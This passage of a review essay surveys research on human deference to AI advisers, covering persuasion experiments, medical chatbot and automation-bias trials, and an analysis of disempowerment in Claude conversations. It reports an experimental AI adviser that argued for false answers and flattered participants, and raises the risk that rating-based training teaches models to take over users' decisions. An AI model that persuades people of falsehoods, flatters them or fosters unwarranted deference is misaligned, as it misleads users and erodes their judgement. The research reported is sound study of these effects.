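Two of the first four questions were ones that the participant had answered confidently and wrongly, so participants who received feedback also learned that their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In Lee and Moray's terms, feedback could lower self-confidence as well as raise or lower trust in the adviser, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

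Trust was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI adviser on the first question switched to its answer, before it had any record. Because trust started so high, bad advice could lower it much more than good advice could raise it. Muir expected the same of machines in general, so feedback matters mainly because it reveals failures.

People also followed advisers they rated as unreliable. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% followed it on the last question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were unsure of their own answers. Even allowing for this, people relied on the adviser considerably more than their ratings would suggest.

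Five short conversations in one session are a poor substitute for months of use. The first three experiments used American students, and none of the four paid people for correct answers. The questions were so hard that a test group got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the adviser against. The adviser also deliberately defended its false answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually errs by accident. However, participants got far better feedback than most users ever do, because it was immediate and indisputable.

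### An AI adviser against a human one

In the fourth experiment, some participants played the adviser, while others were advised by GPT-5, a model from OpenAI. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time.

The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. The comparison is therefore between a well-informed program and people who may not have known or believed what they were saying. Even when human advisers were assigned the correct answer, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A doctor or a physics teacher would presumably have done better. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

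The AI's advantage probably didn't come from its being a machine. The researchers did not tell participants who was advising them. Among those with a human adviser, the 53% who thought it was an AI followed the advice at almost the same rate as those who guessed correctly. If participants had preferred algorithms, as those studied by Logg and colleagues did, the people who thought they had an AI adviser would have followed the advice more often.

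### Patients who asked and doctors who were misled

Bean and colleagues studied whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot. A fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search.

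On their own, the three chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people without them. People with chatbots judged urgency about as well as those without them.

The researchers traced where the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. Users then left half of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

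Neither loss resembles the deference that people fear. A phone measures the car's location, but a chatbot has only what the user types, and a user who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave them out. De Dombal's program avoided this problem because a registrar had examined each patient first. Bean and colleagues' participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting the missing details from users.

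Doctors can describe symptoms properly, yet they too may gain little from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with or without an LLM. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

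A randomised trial in 2025 tested the opposite danger, that doctors would accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined whether errors in an LLM's recommendations would lower the performance of doctors who had training in AI and were free to ignore the recommendations. *Trust or Verify?*, which appears to be the trial's registry entry, lists ChatGPT-4o as the model. A separate listing, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives an enrolment of 44 doctors registered in Pakistan.

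The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx describes a study in which doctors each diagnosed six cases. One group received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT and scored 84.9% on average. The other group averaged 73.3% with suggestions that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. The newsletter reports a drop of 14 points, but the averages differ by 11.6, so the larger figure may be an adjusted estimate.

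If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. A drop that large is serious for patients, but it also implies that the doctors often resisted the bad advice. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measures the harm from ChatGPT's errors but does not show whether doctors would have done better without it.

Radiologists in another experiment resisted much less. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

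### Handing over decisions in real conversations

Experiments show how people use advice that a researcher has arranged, while Sharma and colleagues looked at what users ask for on their own.

Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The team used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 without reading them individually.

The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or with actions that go against their values. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and less than 1% of those on software. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations.

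In the flagged conversations about actions, users asked what to say to a partner or an employer, and Claude often wrote the whole message. Many users accepted it with a word like "perfect", and relatively few objected. In 0.018% of all conversations, the transcript showed signs that someone had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true share is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to return to tell the chatbot.

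These percentages don't measure deference, which Sharma and colleagues distinguish from a loss of power. A person may sensibly defer to a doctor, and in their view someone who gets GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not lost power. The finding that users rarely objected comes only from conversations flagged as risky, and one reason for flagging a conversation was that the user handed over decisions. The finding therefore doesn't show that most Claude users accept most advice.

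Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train their models on such ratings, a model could learn to take over decisions that users would later wish they had made themselves.

### When people have to act

People may be willing to ask an AI for advice but reluctant to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. When participants later considered new tasks, they chose to consult none of the advisers 12% of the time and to let none of them act 38% of the time.

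The tasks were hypothetical and no human adviser was available, so the result is clearer evidence of reluctance to give up control than of a preference for people. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. Some advisers made a mistake, which either the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected. The mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it made the correction. Participants still treated the human as responsible.

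In a more direct test, Longoni and colleagues found that students were more willing to sign up for a stress assessment by a doctor than by a computer. But the experiment predates today's chatbots, and it offered both assessments free. Someone who wants advice at midnight may have only a chatbot to ask. A person can prefer a doctor's advice and still act on a chatbot's, much as a driver might prefer a local guide and still follow the phone's directions.

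### How the conditions of driving carry over

Drivers who use route guidance have several advantages. They learn within minutes whether they have arrived, and their destination seldom changes on the way. Most wrong turns do little harm. In a strange town, drivers know that they don't know the roads, and the directions come without arguments for following them. The table gives a rough judgement of how far these points apply to AI advice.

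| | Code | Medicine | Money | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Mostly | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Stable, checkable goal | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Recoverable errors | Mostly | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Knowledge of one's own ability | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | No agreed measure |
| Advice without an argument | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

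Where a "no" in the table marks a missing condition, people may still rely heavily on the advice but be worse at judging when to trust it. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants followed bad advisers as readily as good ones.

Programmers get the quickest feedback, because they can run the code and see whether it fails. Even then, a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Medical feedback is slower and easier to misread. If nine in ten sore throats clear up whatever the patient does, useless advice will seem right nine times in ten. Financial returns are noisier still. Suppose that an adviser adds two percentage points a year to a saver's returns, but that the gap between the advised portfolio and her own choice varies with a standard deviation of ten points. The number of years she needs before the gain is statistically significant is

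(1.96 × 10 / 2)² ≈ 96

People may never all agree on the answer to a moral question. Someone who follows advice to end a friendship also doesn't find out how the friendship would have gone, just as a driver doesn't find out how another route would have gone.

Programmers can test whether code meets its specification, but not whether the specification is right. Patients mostly want to get well, but they differ in how much risk or discomfort they will accept, and savers differ in the same way. For moral questions, choosing the goal is often the whole problem. When Park and colleagues asked people which of three advisers they would go to, 40% of choices went to one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. Indifference would have produced 33%, so the preference was modest. It suggests that some people want an argument to consider rather than an instruction to follow. If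 so, the compliance rate would be a poor measure of the advice's influence.

The earlier arithmetic implies that people should check advice more as the possible loss grows, but a chatbot's tone gives little sign of which answers could do the most harm. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but not always data that the code has deleted. Bad medical advice may lead to a day in bed, or to death if a patient with a brain haemorrhage stays at home. In Bean and colleagues' study, two users described such a haemorrhage in very similar words, but one response recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. People often can't recover money lost to fraud, or the good opinion of a friend to whom they have sent a cruel message.

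A driver lost in a strange town knows she can't find her own way, but Jones and colleagues' participants misjudged their own ability. Nearly half of their most confident answers were wrong. People who claimed more expertise in a subject were no harder to mislead, though people who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to mislead. Programmers regularly learn their limits when their code fails tests. Patients and savers rarely get such feedback, and there is no agreed way to judge answers to moral questions.

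The effect of argument is the biggest difference from navigation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message stating the answer, roughly equivalent to an arrow. On the last question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The researchers introduced the message as a hint from an "experimental" AI, which may have weakened its effect, but the gap is large.

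Argument also gives people a chance to catch errors. On the first four questions, among participants without feedback, the conversational adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The bare message showed no such difference. Flattery was less helpful to participants. An adviser that opened with it had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random and can't be sure it was the cause. Code is a partial exception, because a persuasive explanation won't make a failing program run.

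However, people can defer to an AI adviser even when it gives no argument. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw only a suggested category and still gave up most of their correct ratings.

### The case for wide deference

People trusted the AI adviser highly before they had evidence that it was reliable, and only quick feedback reduced that trust. Most advice outside programming comes without such feedback, so people are likely to keep following it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that clinicians defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. As models improve, following them will also be right more often, which weakens the reason to keep practising. If people's skills then fade, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, even careful users will have less reason to disagree.

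On this view, we would expect reliance to grow with months of use, even among users who never learn whether the advice was right. People would follow wrong medical and financial advice almost as often as correct advice. They would also become less able to state an opinion before they ask, and would perform worse than they used to when the service is down. A rare, well-publicised failure would reduce use only briefly.

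### The case against

The opposing argument is that people often leave good advice unused. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study used only about half of the relevant suggestions they received, and doctors in Goh and colleagues' study gained two points from using a model when they could have gained 16. Samson and Sumi's commuters left the navigation app running but drove their own way to work, and people may likewise treat a chatbot as one opinion among several.

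Skilled people who get quick feedback can also learn when to reject an AI's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. Teams missed a chance to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time and let a wrong one mislead them 1.7% of the time. With practice, the teams' share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18%. Eight of the nine teams raised their scores by muting an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly, although they usually did so too late. The players were enthusiasts who saw the AI's mistakes within seconds, so the results are better evidence about people such as programmers, who also get quick feedback, than about patients.

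If this argument is right, reliance on AI advisers will stay uneven. It will probably be highest among people new to a subject and lowest among experts, including experts who would benefit from the advice. Better models will probably improve decisions only slowly unless designers also make it easier for people to give the models the right facts and recognise good suggestions. People will probably continue to ask AI about far more decisions than they hand over to it, with the widest gap for actions they can't undo.

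A company that runs a chatbot could test these predictions. For a random sample of questions, it could ask users what they would do before showing them the chatbot's answer, then ask what they decided, and repeat this with the same people a year later. If people had come to defer widely to the chatbot, more of them would have no initial view, and more would switch to its answer whether or not it was right.
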